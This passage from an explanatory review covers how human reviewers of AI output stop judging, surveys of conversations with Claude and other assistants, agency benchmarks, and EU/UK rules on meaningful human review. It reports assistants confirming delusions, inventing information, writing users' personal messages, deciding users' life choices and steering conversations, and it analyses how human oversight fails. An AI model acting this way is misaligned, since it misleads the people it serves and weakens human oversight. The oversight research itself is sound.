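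The interviews also suggest why careful developers give up reviewing. Each time an agent fixes a fault, it may change code elsewhere, so the developer feels obliged to review everything again. One developer who wanted a small change, something like a font size, spent a long time working out code they had not written. Some still kept a strict standard, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues would later ask in meetings exactly how the code worked.

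Seventeen interviews, most of them at one company, can't show how common these habits are, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. The researchers relied on the developers' accounts and did not test the code, so they could not tell which shortcuts let faults through. Mitchell and colleagues use the study to argue that oversight wears down the overseer, but each developer was interviewed only once. The interviews show developers taking shortcuts, but not that the same people had been more careful before. The later paper also doesn't independently confirm the study, since Samir Passi co-wrote both.

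In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on how much freedom to give coding agents, 12 of 21 experienced users worried about losing their understanding of their own code, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. Yet 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened, which suggests that people can see these risks and still not want more interruptions.

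### Doctors on losing skills

Doctors' worries are even less direct evidence. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* reports a May 2026 survey of 118 specialists who examine and treat the lungs with instruments such as bronchoscopes. It found that 73% were concerned that routine use of AI would erode doctors' skills, and 83% that it would keep trainees from developing them. Most worked in places where AI was still rare in their specialty, so they were predicting a loss of skill, and the survey did not test anyone's skill. The direct evidence of lost skill still comes from colonoscopy.

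Only 38% of the doctors already knew the term "automation bias", but 81% called it clinically relevant once the questionnaire had defined it. The two questions were different, so the gap doesn't mean that doctors changed their minds, and defining a danger just before asking whether it matters encourages a yes. Given the 38%, a hospital that asks its staff whether they suffer from automation bias will mostly be asking people who don't know the term. It would do better to ask when they last disagreed with the software and what they did about it.

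A supervisor can pick a few cases that a reviewer approved that morning, ask what in each one supported the decision, and compare the answers with the files. A reviewer who can mention only the AI's recommendation may not have read much else. However, someone who handles 50 claims a day will forget most of them, so a poor answer about one claim proves little. Staff are also likely to be more candid with an outside researcher than with the person who writes their appraisal.

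### Conversations with Claude

Records of conversations don't depend on anyone's memory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for signs that the AI was distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic.

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, rating three categories on four levels from none to severe.

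| Category | What it covers | Severe level |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI supports false or doubtful beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong | The user does so systematically |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve personal values | The user does so in many areas of life |

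A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest. Claude then summarised the behaviour in each conversation, software grouped similar summaries, and a language model described the groups.

Severe reality distortion occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in the other two categories were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases in any category occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health care, but in less than 1% of those about software development, the most common use.

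In the worst cases of action distortion, users asked what to say to a partner, accepted the AI's wording and came back for the next message. Some later regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message may never return to say so.

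Most of these users had asked for a verdict or a script, and few pushed back. Under the study's definition, such deference is harmful only when the person would not endorse the result. A workplace needs a stricter standard, because a claims handler who endorses whatever the AI decides has still stopped doing her job.

### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was still above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below it where they showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because they had noticed and regretted it. Satisfaction scores are therefore least reliable for people who don't realise something has gone wrong.

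The ratings bear on the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues feared, in which developers train AI on the approval of users who have stopped judging. They show that approval alone would reward the wrong conduct. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores an AI's replies during training in place of human raters. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. But in this test, choosing replies this way neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones by much.

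Disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among those that users rated. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The models changed during that year, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed, and users may have become more willing to confide in an AI.

### Who directs the work

Other studies sort conversations by who does what. For its Economic Index report, Anthropic (2025) separated directive conversations, in which the user hands over a whole task, from those in which the user works with the AI or is trying to learn. The directive share rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% about eight months later. Anthropic suggests this happened because better models need fewer corrections and users have grown more confident. The classification doesn't show whether users checked the results, and a user who hands over a whole task but checks the result isn't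 being passive.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring checking. It classified 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviours, such as questioning the AI's reasoning. About an eighth of the conversations produced a document, a program or something similar. In these, users gave more instructions than in other conversations, but they were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. They may have trusted work that looked finished, or they may have tested it elsewhere. Chat records don't show when someone opens the file, finds a mistake and corrects it by hand.

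Users who refined their work over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to question the AI's reasoning as those who didn't. This may be partly because longer conversations give users more chances to question something. The study also included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out users who ask one question, copy the answer and leave. Those users are the closest match in chat records to passive reviewers.

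Researchers can also classify the AI's messages. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) concluded that newer ChatGPT models increasingly steer conversations. The conversations ChatGPT steered also became deeper, especially after the release of GPT-4o. This is a correlation, and users may go further into a topic because the suggestions are good. Still, a supervisor who reads only the employee's messages could mistake a long conversation led by the AI for a sign that the employee was engaged.

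Chat records are also becoming less complete. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coding work was still moving from collaborative chats to more automated workflows. When software sends tasks directly to the AI, there may be no conversation to classify.

### Classifier errors and privacy

All these studies of Claude used Claude models to classify the conversations, and small errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. If the classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 500 false alarms in a million conversations. At a reported rate of 0.076%, it would flag 760 conversations, so about two thirds of them would be mistakes. It would also miss some real cases, and the initial filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

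Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that called everything "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. They warn against treating their figures as precise. Comparisons between topics are safer than the absolute rates, since the classifier's errors would have to differ greatly between relationship advice (8%) and programming (less than 1%) to produce such a large gap.

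Sharma and colleagues worked from summaries of groups of conversations and did not read users' chats without permission. This protects users' privacy but makes the summaries hard to verify, and the researchers saw during development that some weren't entirely faithful to the conversations. They also analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not see a person becoming more dependent over months.

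An employer could learn much more by linking each employee's conversations, but it would also learn who had asked about an illness or a quarrel with a manager. Staff who know this may use a chatbot on their own phones instead, leaving the employer with records mainly of its most cautious employees. A better compromise is to classify conversations automatically, report only totals for large departments, and check the classifier against a sample from volunteers. These totals can't identify a passive reviewer, but they can show which kinds of work to test with planted errors.

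### How assistants treat passive users

An assistant's conduct also matters, because the assistant is present when a reviewer stops asking questions. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether 25 assistants supported people's ability to shape their own future. A language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, 500 for each of six behaviours, and another model scored each reply from 0 to 10 by deducting points for listed faults.

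| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value above, for example, money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a life decision and intends to act on the answer | 39% |
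| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33% |

The low score for learning is the hardest to excuse, because these users had asked for help in working something out themselves, and the typical reply explained the method and then gave the answer. Users who ask about life decisions want the AI to choose, so an assistant that declines is overruling them. The typical reply to these users expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 60% on leaving life decisions to the user, and those of xAI, the developer of Grok, averaged 18%, but Anthropic's did worst at avoiding value manipulation.

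Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank models. People also disagree about what supporting agency means. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, the scoring model agreed moderately well with their average (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), while individual raters agreed much less with the average of the others (0.32). Developers have since replaced the models tested, and behaviour can change abruptly between versions. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. An organisation that has vetted its assistant should therefore test it again after an upgrade.

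Each test was also a single message, but passivity shows up over many messages. A supervisor could have a simulated user accept 20 drafts in a row with just "OK", then ask for one that depends on a missing document, and see whether the assistant points out that the document is missing.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and states that the document plays a crucial role in Claude's training. A supervisor still needs to test what the assistant does, because general rules for a model can't specify which parts of a claim a particular handler is supposed to judge for herself.

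### Should the AI make people think?

Some researchers want assistants to prompt users to think, as well as avoid encouraging dependence. Microsoft Research aims for tools that "push, provoke, and expand our reasoning", and Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction at strategic points. Lee and colleagues distinguish tools that interrupt the user from tools that help her think when she asks. A passive reviewer won't ask, so only an interruption could reach her. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged logic better when an AI phrased its explanations as questions, but this doesn't show that a prompt would re-engage someone who has been accepting the AI's suggestions for hours.

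Users may not tolerate an AI that interrupts them with questions. They gave more thumbs up than usual to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues worried about, and most of the developers surveyed for *Hedwig* wanted few interruptions. The sales representative with the quota would probably click through any question the AI asked. Resistance can also be reasonable. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that an experienced user may know her request is vague and prefer a good guess to a clarifying question.

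A more serious objection is that an AI that decides when people should think also influences what they examine. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims and prompts the handler to look closely at the 100 claims it is least confident about, which contain 20 of the errors. She catches 16 of those, but she relaxes on the other 900 claims and catches only 3 of their 30 errors, for a total of 19. If she had read everything with moderate care and caught half of the errors, she would have found 25. Her responses to the prompts would look excellent, even though she missed 27 errors in the claims the AI was more confident about.

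The handler could do better than before if the prompts were better chosen, so the objection depends on how well the AI can identify the claims it is likely to get wrong. A supervisor can test this by having some prompts appear on randomly chosen claims. If the handler finds many errors in those claims, the AI is directing her attention to the wrong places. The supervisor, rather than the AI's developer, should also control how often prompts appear, because a developer that earns more from longer conversations has a reason to make the AI prompt too often.

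## What regulators and courts accept as a real human decision

An organisation whose reviewers have stopped deciding may also be breaking the law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly agreed. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person contest the decision and have a human review it.

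These rules don't cover decisions in which a person takes a meaningful part, so organisations have a strong incentive to put somebody at the end of the process. The EU's data protection authorities tell organisations not to avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", in guidelines quoted in the Dutch regulator's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). If a claims handler signs whatever the model recommends, her employer is making automated decisions, perhaps without any legal basis for them.

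The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the result. It relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the bank employee's formal right to decide made no difference. The court looked at what determined the outcome for applicants. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score will therefore struggle to show that its staff made the decision, even though a high agreement rate is weak evidence of whether any one employee is thinking.

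### The UK's definition

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part. Until 5 February 2026, the law largely prohibited solely automated decisions of this kind, as the law firm Kingsley Napley explains. Organisations may now make them if they apply certain safeguards, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament added the same definition to *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the sections of the Data Protection Act that set the rules for police forces.

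The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets the phrase in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making, or ADM. It expects five things of the reviewer. She should:

- assess the decision at a point where she can still affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
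- have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits;
- take into account the data behind the decision.

The reviewer should do all this for every decision. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because nobody reviews the decisions in between. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

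The ICO wants the reviewer's assessment to have "actual impact on the outcome", which is ambiguous because a careful reviewer who agrees with a correct recommendation doesn't change the outcome. The ICO's example suggests that a real chance to change it is enough. In it, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, a manager reviews the data and issues a warning, and the ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. A manager who reads the data but would have issued any warning the system suggested might also pass.

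The ICO took comments on the guidance until 29 May 2026, and it was still a draft in late June. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice. The basic idea is older. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO already wanted monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI *and* cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Because of the second condition, a careful claims handler who agrees with the model because it is right would not be flagged, as long as she can show that she assessed its output.

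Under the new law, an organisation with passive reviewers can lawfully do one of two things: make their involvement real, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. The safeguards require it to tell people about the decisions, let them put their side, give them a human review if they ask for one, and let them contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this later review human intervention and distinguishes it from human involvement, which comes before the decision. Someone who only handles complaints therefore doesn't make the original decisions human.

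### What the ICO found at more than 30 employers

Many employers had taken neither option, because they didn't know they needed to. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about the tools they use to score and filter job applicants. It concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Most believed that their tools only supported the decisions of hiring managers, who looked at the scores on a dashboard and picked candidates for the next stage.

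The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In a case study in its *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review everyone. The manager concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the decisions about red candidates solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. The same manager can therefore make a real decision about one applicant and simply accept the tool's rating for another. Supervisors will miss this if they have only the manager's average review time, so they should compare the times for red and green candidates.

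The employers volunteered, and the ICO stresses that this was neither an audit nor an investigation. It examined their processes, their privacy information for candidates, and their data protection impact assessments, which are written analyses of the risks to the people concerned. The ICO's *Key findings* explains that the work didn't cover outcomes, so nobody tested whether a manager would have overruled the tool when it marked a good candidate red. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than the rest. The findings are good evidence that employers misjudge their own processes, but they don't show how often managers catch the tool's mistakes.

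The ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one person 833 hours, or nearly 21 weeks of full-time work. Suppose the company instead declares its rejections automated, and one in 50 of the 9,900 rejected applicants asks for a human review. At a quarter of an hour each, those reviews would take about 50 hours. Declaring the automation can therefore take much less staff time than real human involvement in every decision. Having a manager glance at the candidates rated red takes even less, and on paper it looks the same as a review until a regulator investigates.

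### Dutch and EU guidance

The Dutch regulator published its guidance on 23 July 2025, after a consultation. Its March draft consists mostly of questions for organisations to ask themselves, in four parts: the human, technology and design, process, and governance. The final version kept the draft's structure and its advice to monitor override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

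In the draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens especially values what the reviewer knows that the algorithm doesn't. For example, an algorithm may flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late, while the reviewer can see that he had a dentist's appointment. The regulator declines to set a minimum time per case because the right time depends on the decision. It also suggests several of the tests covered in earlier sections. An organisation can count overrides as a starting point for further investigation, give reviewers some cases without the algorithm, have them decide before they see its output, or plant errors, which the regulator calls "mystery shopping". None of these tests is compulsory, and the regulator warns that the draft is not a checklist.

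The draft also explains why a low override count may reflect fear. The handbook for staff in the Polish job centres that used the profiling tool said that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question the algorithm, so an organisation that follows the advice to count overrides needs to tell staff what it will do with the numbers.

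In August 2025, the same regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wrote to the Dutch government about the more than 100 tools that the tax administration (Belastingdienst) uses to select people and businesses for checks. In that letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the regulator concluded from the administration's own answers that some selections involved no human, and that for others the administration didn't know. It demanded a plan for testing the tools by 1 December. In its reply, the Belastingdienst summarised the complaint as human involvement that was sometimes missing or that it had not yet been able to demonstrate. The administration's not knowing was itself a failing, because an organisation must be able to prove its compliance.

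The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices the EU's own institutions, is more sceptical about reviewers than either national regulator. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) offers no legal interpretation, but it rejects several assumptions that organisations make about human oversight, including that reviewers have real authority and that they know what to do. If reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to apply oversight accordingly. The EDPS also calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes. This test is much harder to meet than the ICO's, because a reviewer could satisfy all five of the ICO's criteria without improving any decisions.

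The EDPS suggests that auditors check whether reviewers rely uncritically on the output, could form a judgement before seeing it, have the information they need on screen, and are encouraged at work to disagree. It recommends simulated anomalies to keep reviewers alert, citing the images of weapons projected into airport scans. It accepts sampling more readily than the ICO does when there are too many decisions to check them all, but notes that the harm may already have happened by the time anyone looks. Under UK law, checking a sample doesn't make the unchecked decisions human ones. A supervisor's blind checks are instead meant to test whether the people reviewing all the decisions are doing their job.

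### The AI Act's clause on over-reliance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies no matter how much a human contributes to the decision. Developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

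Awareness is a weak protection. The physicians who had taken a course on AI still reasoned less accurately when it misled them, and one of the engineering students knowingly accepted a diagnosis that the readings contradicted. A developer could comply with the clause by putting a warning on the screen, without anyone having to check whether it changed anything.

For systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The second check adds little if both people tend to accept the software's match, as the calculation with two reviewers who copied the same AI showed. The rule would work better if the second person had to compare the images without knowing that the software had declared a match.

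These duties don't yet apply. Under a July 2026 amendment, they start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 is the main EU rule against token reviewers.

### Uber's symbolic reviews

The best-known judgment on token review comes from Amsterdam. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them much of their income, and the drivers demanded an explanation under the GDPR. Uber answered that the decisions weren't automated because employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the reviews were only a symbolic act, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports.

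Two facts counted against Uber. Nobody at the company had personal contact with the drivers before it closed their accounts, a point also recorded in WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023). Uber also had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewing employees had. Uber had claimed a human decision, the drivers disputed it, and Uber's evidence was too weak, so the court didn't need proof that these employees had clicked "approve" without reading.

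A company in Uber's position could have shown the court how many drivers its reviewers had cleared after the software flagged them. Or it could have tested the reviewers by adding the accounts of drivers it knew to be innocent to the queue and reporting how many they cleared. Phoning each driver would probably have impressed the court too, but it would be weaker evidence than the test, because an employee can listen politely and then do what the software recommended.

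The court also ruled that day on two other cases, one about how Uber allocated and priced rides and one mainly about how Ola, another ride-hailing company, profiled drivers and scored them for fraud. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on all three rulings, notes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about how the algorithms worked. Uber was slow to comply, and by October it owed €584,000, at €4,000 a day, for not explaining its decisions about two drivers, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023). In a collective claim on drivers' behalf, WIE International now alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting pay and allocating rides without human intervention. The court has yet to rule on that claim.

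### Comparing the legal evidence with what catches errors

The evidence that regulators ask for overlaps only partly with the evidence that reviewers catch errors.

| Evidence | Who asks for it | What it tells a supervisor about caught errors |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to override | ICO, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, EDPS | Reviewers can't correct anything without it, but people in most experiments had it and still accepted wrong advice |
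| Competence | ICO, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, EDPS | Helps. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, though far from perfectly |
| Enough time | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, EDPS | A few seconds rule out a review, but several minutes don't prove one |
| Access to the case file | ICO, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, EDPS | Probably helped the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, but some engineering students opened every reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis |
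| Override counts | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Little, without the AI's error rate |
| Reasons for accepting or rejecting | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Useful if somebody reads them, but requiring them only for overrides discourages overriding, a fault reported of the Home Office's IPIC tool |
| Planted errors | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, EDPS | Measure the catch rate directly |

The radiologists' advantage came from knowing mammograms, whereas the ICO's competence criterion concerns understanding the AI system, which may not help much. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices were significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation. A supervisor with a small training budget should probably spend it on teaching the task before teaching how the model works.

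A claims handler might have full authority, a training certificate, ten minutes per claim and a written reason for every decision. She could satisfy all five of the ICO's criteria and still catch only one error in ten, perhaps because she copies her reasons from the AI's explanation. A colleague with four minutes per claim and no paperwork might catch eight in ten. An inspector who saw only the documents would rate the first handler higher.

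Regulators still have a good reason to ask for these documents, because the legal question concerns one decision about one person. An applicant who contests a refused loan needs to know whether somebody considered her application, and a catch rate of 80% on planted errors can't show that. A supervisor needs the records to answer her and the catch rate to know whether the arrangement works. The ICO's *Human review*, a page of its audit toolkit, covers the conditions for review (qualifications, manageable caseloads, training and independence), and organisations could add planted errors to that list fairly easily.

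The law also protects more than accuracy. The Dutch regulator connects human judgement with human dignity, and some people would want a person to decide about them even if the machine made fewer mistakes. This can be a problem for supervisors when the AI is so good that the reviewer should always accept its answer, because a regulator could fairly call those decisions automated. Under UK law, it would be sensible for the organisation to acknowledge that they are automated and apply the safeguards. In the EU, it would first need one of the three exceptions.

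### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies then make faulty systems look acceptable, because a human is supposedly checking them, and let agencies and vendors escape responsibility. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system.

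Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports the first step. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and recruiters and bankers who could overrule a discriminatory AI mostly left its bias in place. Human review also did little to stop Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients debt notices after comparing their reported income with tax records. According to the EDPS, staff who were formally responsible for checking the notices processed many without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

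But Green's claim is too strong for some workplaces. The hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode wrong scores more often than right ones, and the judge in Wisconsin, who overruled her tool in a quarter of cases, did at least as well as the tool. The workers and the judge had information that their tools lacked and experience of deciding without them. A rule that required those conditions would be more defensible than one that required only a person's involvement.

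Green's argument that weak reviewers legitimise a system holds only if nobody checks whether those reviewers really decide. Uber relied on its reviewers as a defence, and the appeal court rejected it. Under data protection law a symbolic reviewer doesn't protect the company, which has a duty to make the review real. This answers Green in cases that reach a court, but the drivers had to sue and then appeal to get that far. The employers who spoke to the ICO had treated their tools as decision support without anyone objecting, so Green's argument holds for their candidates, most of whom would have had no reason to complain.

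A 2018 crash illustrates his worry about blame. A self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show. Investigators criticised both the driver and Uber, which had not ensured that she was paying attention. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She failed at her job, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, because, as Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, they struggle to keep watching when almost nothing happens.

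In its draft, the Dutch regulator repeats a point that Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, made at a 2024 event: reviewers can be blamed for harm caused by the algorithm's design or by the decision to use it. The regulator wants reviewers to be free to go against the algorithm without being punished for mistakes, but it also says that wrong decisions should have consequences, and it doesn't explain how an employer can do both. The EDPS wants each failure to be investigated, and wants investigators to ask why the system allowed it before they ask why the reviewer didn't stop it.

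Johann Laux, whose 2023 proposal the EDPS summarises, would keep human oversight but design it on the assumption that the overseers will fail or have interests of their own. Organisations would have to justify each system in a detailed report, rotate the people who supervise it, have several people decide together, publish the results of tests of their human oversight, and face legal challenges. Like Green, Laux wants evidence that the oversight works. Green wants that evidence before an agency switches the system on, which protects the first people it affects, while most of Laux's safeguards apply to a system already in use. Tests before launch aren't enough on their own, because reviewers who catch errors in the first month may have stopped looking by the end of the year.

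## Trials of review procedures

Green and Laux both want evidence that human oversight works. Researchers have tested several procedures for keeping reviewers involved, with mostly disappointing results. Experts recommend other procedures that so far are supported only by argument.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An independent first judgement is one kind of "cognitive forcing", which is any step that interrupts a habitual decision and makes the person think. Doctors used such steps before they had AI, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports mixed results. A checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in written cases, but in another experiment, training students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

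Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs for AI advice with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three meals out of four. Some participants worked alone, and some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of the forcing designs, in which they decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

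| Picked the right ingredient | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown straight away | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but they still did far worse on those meals than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely rose, because people followed the AI less when it was right. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient in about 67% of meals with forcing, compared with 72% when they saw the suggestion straight away. Forcing gained 19 points on the AI's errors and lost about 5 on its correct answers, so it raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. With an AI that is wrong in one case in 20, the same behaviour would lower accuracy by nearly four points.

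The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a simple delay. Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, people did better with the designs they liked and trusted less. On the whole task, choosing both the ingredient to replace and its replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a later experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing procedures did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

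### The heart-sound trial

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested having medical staff make an independent first judgement while the AI was malfunctioning. The 48 participants, recruited in Germany, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

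Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the moving picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

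Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. In the last block, those who had judged first were right 52% of the time, and those who had seen the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake meant accepting the AI's answer, and the last-block percentages are also the share of AI errors that participants caught.

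The 12.5-point gap could be due to chance rather than harm from judging first, because with 24 people in each group its standard error is about 7 points. Over the whole trial the groups did about equally well, so the safer conclusion is that judging first did not help.

After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 reported a decline, 8 in the group that judged first and 10 in the other. Experience made no difference to the results.

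A real system would rarely fail so fast or so completely. Unlike the participants, real doctors can examine the patient and have to deal with queues and interruptions. All participants saw the four blocks in the same order, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of the AI's decline from other effects of time, such as tiredness. But in the group that judged first, the accuracy of first answers stayed about the same throughout, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

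### Why people gave up right answers

In the last block, every switch to the AI's answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The participants had already interpreted the evidence correctly and committed to an answer, but many still switched.

The number they had been given helps explain this. Suppose a doctor believes that she is right 80% of the time and the AI 96% of the time, and that their errors are independent. On a yes/no question, the chance that only the AI is right is 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192, and the chance that only she is right is 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032. When they disagree, the odds are therefore six to one in favour of the AI. Switching is sensible given what she believes, and her mistake is to keep believing that the AI is right 96% of the time.

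A participant does have a sign that something is wrong, which is how often she disagrees with the AI. At those accuracies she should disagree in about two cases out of ten, but with an AI that is always wrong she disagrees in eight. This could mean that the AI has failed or that she is hearing badly, and the trial gave her no feedback to show which. Participants seem to have blamed themselves. By the third block they were less confident in their first answers, although those answers were no worse than before. Their trust in the AI fell clearly only in the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI.

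If they are right, supervisors should tell reviewers how accurate the AI has been on recent checked cases instead of repeating the developer's accuracy figure, but this remedy is untested.

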